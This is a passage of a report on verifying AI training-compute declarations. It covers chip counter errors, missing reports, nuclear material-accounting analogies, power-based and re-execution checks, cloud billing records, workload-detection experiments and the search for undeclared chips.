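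For an AI chip, the reference could be the test multiplication described earlier. If individual chips vary by 5% around a shared error, testing 100 of them determines the shared error to within about 0.5%, and the verifier can then correct for it. But the test only reveals errors that occur during it, so the verifier couldn't use it to correct for padding in the real training run.

The running example's total, before rounding to 1.03, is 1.026 × 10^26 operations. These are the ranges for different errors:

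| Error in the chips' counts | Total, × 10^26 | Is it above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent for each chip | 1.0257–1.0263 | Yes |
| 2%, shared | 1.005–1.047 | Yes |
| 3%, shared | 0.995–1.057 | Undecided |
| 5%, shared | 0.975–1.077 | Undecided |

With a shared uncertainty of 3%, the signed reports can't show whether the model is above the states' threshold, even if every chip reports and every signature is valid. Sampling more chips of the same kind wouldn't help. The verifier would need a better calibration or a different kind of evidence.

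### Chips that don't report

Now suppose the counts are exact, but 1% of the chips, or 300, never report. The verifier has to choose what to assume about them:

| Assumption about the 300 chips | Total, × 10^26 |
|---|---|
| They did nothing | 1.016 |
| They worked as hard as the others | 1.026 |
| They worked at the peak BF16 rate throughout | 1.041 |
| They worked at the peak FP8 rate throughout | 1.067 |

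If missing reports count as zero, an operator could get the total below 10^26 by withholding the reports of fewer than 3% of its chips. Using the average instead is reasonable if the reports went missing by accident, but an operator who wanted to hide work would withhold the reports of its busiest chips.

Assuming that the missing chips ran at peak removes that incentive. For the missing 1% of chips, this adds as much as 2.5% to the total, because a chip's peak is 2.5 times the work it does at 40% utilization. If the operator can't show that the chips used BF16, the calculation uses the FP8 rate, which doubles the addition to 5%.

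This rule can be unfair to an honest developer. If 1% of the chips failed to report and the verifier assumed those chips ran at peak BF16 throughput, a model that took 0.99 × 10^26 operations would be counted as 1.006 × 10^26. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that cautious assumptions in compute accounting can leave honest operators unable to explain their own use. For estimates based on chip-hours, they suggest that the verifier assume the best utilization achievable in practice rather than a large overestimate.

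Weekly reports make the problem much smaller. If 300 chips break down during the run, each has already reported its work up to the previous week, so the verifier has to fill in only half a week per chip on average. Even if the verifier assumes the chips ran at peak speed for that time, this adds less than 0.1% to the total. The harsh assumption then mainly penalizes chips that never reported.

### How nuclear inspectors treat unexplained differences

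Nuclear inspectors have long experience of records that don't quite add up. For each area of a nuclear facility, they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF). The US Department of Energy gives the formula in a glossary:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the amount of material at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the amount measured at the end. If a store's records show that it started with 100 kilograms, received 20 and shipped 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 89, the MUF is one kilogram.

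Whether that is suspicious depends on the material. In areas that hold separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, the MUF should be zero, and any other result needs an investigation. In areas that process powders or liquids, the US Department of Energy expects some difference because every measurement is uncertain. The operator combines the uncertainties of all four quantities to estimate how large a difference measurement error could explain.

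Training compute needs both approaches. Chips are items, so a register of 30,000 should match exactly 30,000 chips, and one missing chip calls for an explanation. Operations are more like a liquid. In compute accounting, the equivalent of the MUF is

U = operations counted − operations explained

Suppose the count for the cluster in the running example is 1.40 × 10^26 operations. The developer attributes 1.37 × 10^26 of them to training and full recomputation, which leaves 0.03 × 10^26 unexplained. If the count is accurate to 1% and the developer's figure to 2%, their combined uncertainty is also about 0.03 × 10^26, so the difference is within the expected error. A hidden run of 10^25 operations would add 0.10 × 10^26, which would stand out because it is more than three times the uncertainty.

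In a cluster ten times larger, the same percentages would give an uncertainty of 3.1 × 10^25, and the verifier could no longer detect a hidden run of 10^25. Nuclear inspectors have had trouble with large facilities too. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* cites a 1990 paper by Marvin Miller of MIT, who argued that technical and political obstacles kept the IAEA from meeting its detection goals at plants processing large amounts of plutonium.

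The developer's declarations need checking too, because it could account for hidden work by declaring the same job twice or by submitting a program with calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for near-identical jobs and limiting how many a developer may declare. They think unused calculations in a program would be harder to find.

#### Rough checks and precise checks

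*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how IAEA inspectors combine two kinds of measurement. Quick, rough measurements of many containers reveal whether somebody took a lot of material from a few of them. Inspectors also measure a random sample precisely to find small thefts from many containers. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of 90–95% for the most sensitive nuclear material.

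A verifier who compared all 30,000 weekly reports would quickly notice if hundreds of chips reported no operations. Suppose the operator instead made 3,000 chips undercount by 30% each, which would bring the total down to 0.995 × 10^26 operations. By precisely testing 22 random chips, the verifier would have a 90% chance of including at least one altered chip, and testing 29 would raise this to 95%. The tests only work if the operator cannot restore the correct count while they are running.

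Two practices from nuclear accounting would also be useful. The IAEA matches each facility's record of a shipment with the receiver's record. When a model moves between data centres, the verifier could compare the operation count recorded by the sender with the one recorded by the receiver. Nuclear facilities also report whether they measured a quantity themselves or relied on an earlier or outside measurement. A compute report should similarly mark the figures that the verifier filled in for missing chips.

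#### When a difference remains

A verifier should treat an unexplained difference as a reason to inquire, not as proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for handling ambiguous findings under an international agreement. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the site or job, for example by testing more chips there. If that isn't enough, it can demand more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties. A regulator dealing with a total between 0.995 and 1.057 × 10^26 would probably need only the first two steps.

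In the 1990s, the IAEA found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) says these led to the country's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and to international sanctions. It presents nuclear accountancy as one part of a system that also includes site inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images.

Computing is harder to account for than nuclear material in one respect. An inspector who doubts a measurement of nuclear material can weigh it again, because the material is still there at the end of the period. A verifier can't recount operations after a chip has performed them, and has to look for other traces of the work, such as the electricity the chip used.

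## Check the total against evidence from outside the chip

A verifier can check a reported total without the chips' counters by measuring how long the chips ran and how much electricity they used, and by repeating a small part of the declared training. In an experiment on two data-centre chips, estimates based on power readings were typically off by about 10%. With that error, a verifier couldn't distinguish 0.99 × 10^26 operations from 1.03 × 10^26, but could still notice that a developer had reported only half of its training compute. Experiments on real hardware have used at most eight chips at a time. None of these methods can find work in a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about.

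### Compare total use with declared use

Baker and colleagues describe three methods of compute accounting that rely on sensors outside the chips:

| Method | Total use | Use explained by declared work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Hours in which the chips were active | Declared operations / (peak operations per hour × MFU) |
| Energy | Operations estimated from power draw | Declared operations × (HFU / MFU) |
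| Physical signatures | Hours in which the chips were active | Active hours in which the power draw or data traffic looked like the declared work |

As before, MFU covers only the operations that the model required, while HFU includes repeated ones.

#### Chip-hours

An electricity meter on the supply to each server can show when its chips are active. In the running example, the chips are active for 72 million chip-hours. An H100 can perform 3.56 × 10^18 dense BF16 operations an hour, so at an MFU of 40% the declared 1.03 × 10^26 operations account for all 72 million chip-hours.

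The result depends heavily on the MFU the verifier assumes. If the verifier thinks a well-run cluster could reach 50%, the declared work accounts for only 57.6 million hours. The other 14.4 million hours would be enough for 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than twice the European threshold, although the developer may have run its cluster less efficiently than others.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give the operator technical help to reach the assumed utilization, which would also lower the operator's costs. The verifier could also watch the pattern of power use, which might shift if a change made training more efficient than expected. Under an international agreement, the verifier may have to check the chips' peak rate as well, in case the chipmaker is helping the operator. It could compare the chips with known ones, or remove their layers one by one and scan the circuits.

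#### Energy

The energy method converts electricity into operations:

operations = ∫ P(t) × η(t) dt

P(t) is the power in watts that the chips draw at time t, and η(t) is the number of operations they perform per joule. Suppose each chip in the running example draws 600 watts on average. The 30,000 chips then use 1.56 × 10^14 joules in 100 days, or about 43 gigawatt-hours. At 0.66 trillion operations per joule, they perform 1.03 × 10^26 operations.

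Measuring the power is much easier than finding η, because the energy per operation depends on what the chip is calculating. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on an A100 with 60 combinations of number format, input values and data location. The energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold difference. The number format alone changed the energy by a factor of 13.5. The input values changed it by a factor of about 1.9, since a chip uses less energy when it multiplies zeros. Data location changed it by only 4%, but the researchers expect a larger effect in programs that spend more time moving data.

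Even if the verifier knows that all the work used a 16-bit format, the range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. The electricity in the running example could then correspond to 0.71 to 1.41 × 10^26 operations. The H100 will have different values, but a similar spread would leave the verifier unable to tell whether the model is above or below the states' threshold.

Chips also use electricity when they aren't calculating. The idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been running. Across 30,000 chips, that 33-watt difference adds up to about one megawatt, more than 5% of the power in the running example.

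Kimpson and colleagues then calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed even with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format. The figure fell to 0.059 when the verifier could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and several other restrictions applied. For the cluster in the running example, that fraction would be 1.5 × 10^25 operations, still more than the European threshold. These figures are upper limits because the calculation combines the worst value of every unknown quantity, and a real program may not be able to reach all of them at once.

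A few ordinary meters can measure a whole data centre, but their readings include energy used by cooling and other equipment, which the verifier has to subtract. Separate sensors for every chip would be more precise, but thousands of them would have to be fitted between the chips and their power supplies. In either case, inspectors would need to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the readings with the capacity of the cooling equipment and the heat the building gives off.

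The estimate includes repeated operations, so the verifier has to multiply the declared operations by HFU / MFU before comparing them with the estimate. With full recomputation, the ratio is 4/3, and the declared work in the running example accounts for 1.37 × 10^26 operations. The verifier and the operator could agree on a maximum ratio in advance. Setting it to one, the strictest limit, would rule out recomputation and make training considerably less efficient.

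#### Physical signatures

The signature method compares patterns in power draw or data traffic over time instead of converting energy into operations. The verifier checks how many of the cluster's hours show the pattern expected from a declared job. It can get that pattern by running the job on similar chips of its own or by calculating it from a model of the job.

A cluster's pattern of power use could reveal undeclared activity even if its total energy use looked normal. The pattern is weaker evidence of the number of operations, because a job might produce nearly the same pattern while performing more or fewer operations than the operator claims. Baker and colleagues regard this as an open question that needs testing.

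### Repeat part of the declared work

The accounting only works if the declared job took place. The verifier can check this through partial re-execution, which means repeating randomly chosen pieces of the job. For training, the verifier loads a saved checkpoint, repeats the steps up to the next checkpoint and compares the resulting parameters with those the developer saved. For inference, it runs the model again on a random sample of inputs.

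In the running example, a checkpoint every ten minutes would divide the run into 14,400 intervals of 24 steps each. Repeating one interval takes 7.2 × 10^21 operations, or about 17 hours on 300 H100s at the same utilization. If the developer had invented a tenth of the intervals, a random sample of 22 would have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The 300 chips would need a little over two weeks to repeat all 22 intervals, which make up 0.15% of the original training.

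The verifier can also count the sample's operations with the performance counters on its own machines, which the operator doesn't control, and scale the count up to the whole run. This makes re-execution the most precise outside check, at least for work the developer has declared.

The repeated results may not match exactly, because they can depend on the type of chip and on small random differences in how it runs. In some training experiments, these mismatches were small compared with the signs of a false record. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make a false record harder to produce, such as checking that the developer shuffled its data in a provably random order and that memorization at each checkpoint is strongest for the most recent training data.

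Reinforcement learning can't use a fixed random order when the model generates its own data during training. This gap is serious because the main reinforcement learning run for Reflection's Beam model used more than twice as much chip-time as its pre-training.

Re-execution also requires the developer's model, data and code. To keep them secret, Baker and colleagues propose a small cluster that the verifier and the operator have both secured. Re-execution demands much more of the developer than weekly counts do, so a regulator would probably reserve it for random audits and disputes.

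Even a perfect match wouldn't prove that the declaration was complete. A developer who declared only 50 of the 100 days could pass every re-execution test but would leave 36 million chip-hours unexplained.

### Use the cloud provider's records

When a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider has an independent record of how many it used and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" based on these records. The provider would estimate each customer's operations with the hardware formula that developers can use in Europe, multiplying the peak rate, utilization, active seconds and number of chips. If it can't measure utilization, it could assume a default value or estimate the operations from power use. It would then add up the customer's jobs, check them against the hours billed, and report the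 result twice a year to an accredited auditor or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

The proposal is meant for possible future limits on how much compute foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers, but the same records could help check training compute. Avellar and Grunewald think the audits could start within about a year, far sooner than new chips could be ready. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium.

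The provider's bills would expose a developer who left chips out of its report. If the developer omitted the 750 chips that keep the running example above 10^26 operations, the bills would show 1.8 million chip-hours missing from its report. The provider has a financial reason to record those hours correctly because it charges for them.

Utilization remains the weak point of an estimate based on bills. For 72 million billed hours, a default utilization of 30% gives 0.77 × 10^26 operations, and 50% gives 1.28 × 10^26. If the chips signed their operation counts, the bills would mainly be a check that every rented chip had reported.

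A customer could also split its work among several providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform where providers share information about their customers, similar to the systems banks use to detect fraud. But none of this helps with a company that owns its data centres, because the company would be the only source of the records.

### What the experiments found

#### Estimating operations from power

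In 2026, a researcher tested how well external readings could predict the number of training operations run on two Nvidia V100s, which are older data-centre chips. The researcher ran 88 model configurations ten times each. The researcher used two thirds of the configurations to calibrate the estimate and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 200 random splits. A software library that tracks the size of every matrix provided the correct operation count.

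The power-only estimate had the form

C = (E − P₀ × t) / e

where E is the energy used above the idle level, P₀ is the fixed extra power that any job needs, t is the job's duration and e is the energy per operation. Its median error was 12.9%. Adding data on memory activity and traffic between the two chips made the estimate slightly worse, with a median error of 15.1%. A small neural network that combined all these readings with the duration of the job reduced it to 10.4%.

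An earlier version of the experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer with an Nvidia chip. Its estimates had a mean error of 4.5% over 21 configurations, but in 59% of the random splits, the estimate for at least one configuration was off by more than 10%. The two experiments used different configurations and measures of error, so they aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to expect errors to shrink on larger systems.

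Each experiment used only one number format (16-bit on the V100s and 32-bit on the Jetson), so neither tested the effect of changing formats, which was the biggest source of variation that Kimpson and colleagues found. Both also used short training programs with random data. They read power from sensors built into the hardware, but a verifier who doesn't trust the operator would need separate meters.

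Having more chips wouldn't solve the problem either. Chips that train the same model probably share most of this error, so it wouldn't cancel out.

#### Recognizing training

Other experiments tried to identify what kind of work a chip was doing, which can help check the operator's job labels.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200, with up to eight chips in one machine. Their classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was consistently above 90% when the classifier had learned on one data-centre chip and was tested on another, but often fell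 below 50% when it had learned on a consumer chip and was tested on a different model.

The classifier labeled about 3% of the runs without training as training. In a cluster of 30,000 chips that only served customer requests, that rate would produce about 900 false positives in a single check. The method also assumes that the operator can't alter the readings, which isn't true of existing chips.

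In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that assumption by putting a current sensor around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on language models that weren't in its training data. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the software updated the parameters, because the chip then spends most of its time moving data.

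*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested the signature method on the same type of chip. The detector learned only what idle time and declared inference looked like, and flagged anything different. In 23.4 hours of recordings, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of which was idle time. At that rate, 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour.

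The declared work also has to stay recognizable over time. In a smaller test, a detector trained on a few minutes of inference from one day flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. When Kimpson left out the stage in which a model reads the user's input, the detector flagged all work from that stage as undeclared. A company that serves many models would therefore have to record every type of work, preferably over several days and under the verifier's supervision. The verifier should also run a known training job from time to time to check that the detector still flags it.

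*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers metering the power of a whole data centre instead of one chip. Training repeats similar steps, so its power draw rises and falls in a fairly regular rhythm, and the paper's detector follows that rhythm as it slowly changes. Metering the whole data centre would require far fewer sensors, but the paper's power data came from a simulation.

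When researchers tested these methods against deceptive operators, detection rates ranged from nearly 100% to below 50%, so no method is reliable enough to use alone.

| Test | Hardware | Result with cooperative operators | Distance from a frontier cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations from power | Two V100s | 10.4% median error | Old chips, one number format, short jobs and built-in sensors |
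| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy | No jobs across many machines; depends on readings that operators can alter |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 | 97% accuracy | One chip, and models of at most 21 billion parameters |
| Kimpson | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | One chip, a model with 168 million parameters and only half an hour of inference in the false-alarm test |
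| *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | None | Detection in simulated data | No measurements from a real data centre |

Even a perfect classifier wouldn't show which inference counts towards training compute. A verifier who counted only the hours that looked like training would miss most of Beam's main reinforcement learning run, because about 80% of its resources went to inference.

### What a 10% error can resolve

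Suppose the true total is 1.03 × 10^26 operations and an outside estimate is never off by more than 10%. The estimate will be between 0.92 and 1.13 × 10^26. How useful this is depends on what the developer reported:

| Reported total, × 10^26 | Can the estimate show that the report is too low? | Can it show that the report is outside Europe's 30% margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Almost never | No |
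| 0.80 | Yes | No |
| 0.51 | Yes | Yes |

Under the same rule used for a counter's error, the estimate has to exceed the report by 43% to prove a breach of the European margin. A developer who reported half the true total would be well beyond that limit.

The V100 experiment doesn't justify quite so much confidence, because its median error was 10.4% and half of its errors were larger. If the error could be as high as 20%, the estimate would have to exceed the report by 56% to prove a breach. If the report gave half the true total, the lowest possible estimate would be 60% above it, so the verifier could still prove the breach, but only just.

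An outside estimate is therefore a poor substitute for signed counts near a threshold, but it can reveal large failures in the counting system. If a firmware flaw made all 30,000 chips report only half their operations, every signature would still be valid, but the chips in the running example would appear to use 3.0 picojoules per operation instead of 1.5. A switch to a shorter number format wouldn't explain the increase, because it normally lowers the energy per operation.

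These kinds of evidence are also harder to falsify together, because an operator who wanted to hide half of a run would have to make the signed counts, electricity readings, cloud bills and saved checkpoints all agree.

### Chips that nobody declared

A counter records only the work of its own chip. If a developer declares 30,000 chips and trains on another 10,000 elsewhere, the declared chips can report correct totals and pass every test. In 100 days, the other 10,000 could perform 0.34 × 10^26 operations at the same utilization, and an electricity meter in the declared building wouldn't register the electricity they used.

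Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for known ones. The evidence has to come from people and the physical world. Large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of employees, some of whom may be willing to report a hidden site. Verifiers can interview staff and look for inconsistencies, and governments can use their intelligence agencies. Satellite images can also help, although Baker and colleagues consider them less robust. In the running example, 10,000 hidden chips would draw about 6 megawatts before cooling.

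A regulator can also check declarations against sales records. If a company bought 40,000 chips and declares 30,000, the regulator can ask where the rest are. Avellar and Grunewald note that US export records show how many chips a customer has received over time, but not how many it has now. They suggest requiring customers to keep inventories, as some data centres that buy US chips already must. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with these inventories, or ask a customer at short notice to return randomly chosen chips.

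Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men connected with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and set up non-working replica servers for an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and examine their labels for tampering.

### When the figures don't match

Suppose the signed counts add up to 0.51 × 10^26 operations, while the electricity use suggests 1.03 × 10^26. The gap is too large to be an ordinary error in the estimate, so the verifier should open an inquiry and take these steps in order:

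1. **Ask for an explanation.** The verifier shows the operator both totals and sets a deadline for a reply. There may be an innocent cause. The meter could have included the cooling system, or the chips could have spent much of their time on programs that move a lot of data and do little arithmetic.
2. **Inspect the records.** The verifier compares the weekly counts with the electricity readings, job logs and bills to find out when the gap appeared. If it began on day 60, the search can concentrate on what changed that week. Records that the operator submitted before anyone asked about the gap are stronger evidence than those it produces afterwards.
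3. **Re-run a sample.** The verifier repeats some of the declared work on trusted chips of the same model and measures the energy. If the work really needs 3.0 picojoules per operation, the reported total is plausible. If it needs only 1.5, half of the electricity still has no explanation.
4. **Widen the inquiry.** The verifier tests the counters on more chips, checks the operator's other sites and cloud providers, and interviews staff. It also looks for purchases of chips that the operator hasn't declared.

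The first two steps should resolve most differences, and they take little effort and reveal few secrets. The third requires access to the developer's model and data, so the verifier should first rule out simple mistakes such as a wrongly placed meter. A regulator should consider penalties only if a large gap remains after the fourth step, or if the operator refuses to cooperate.
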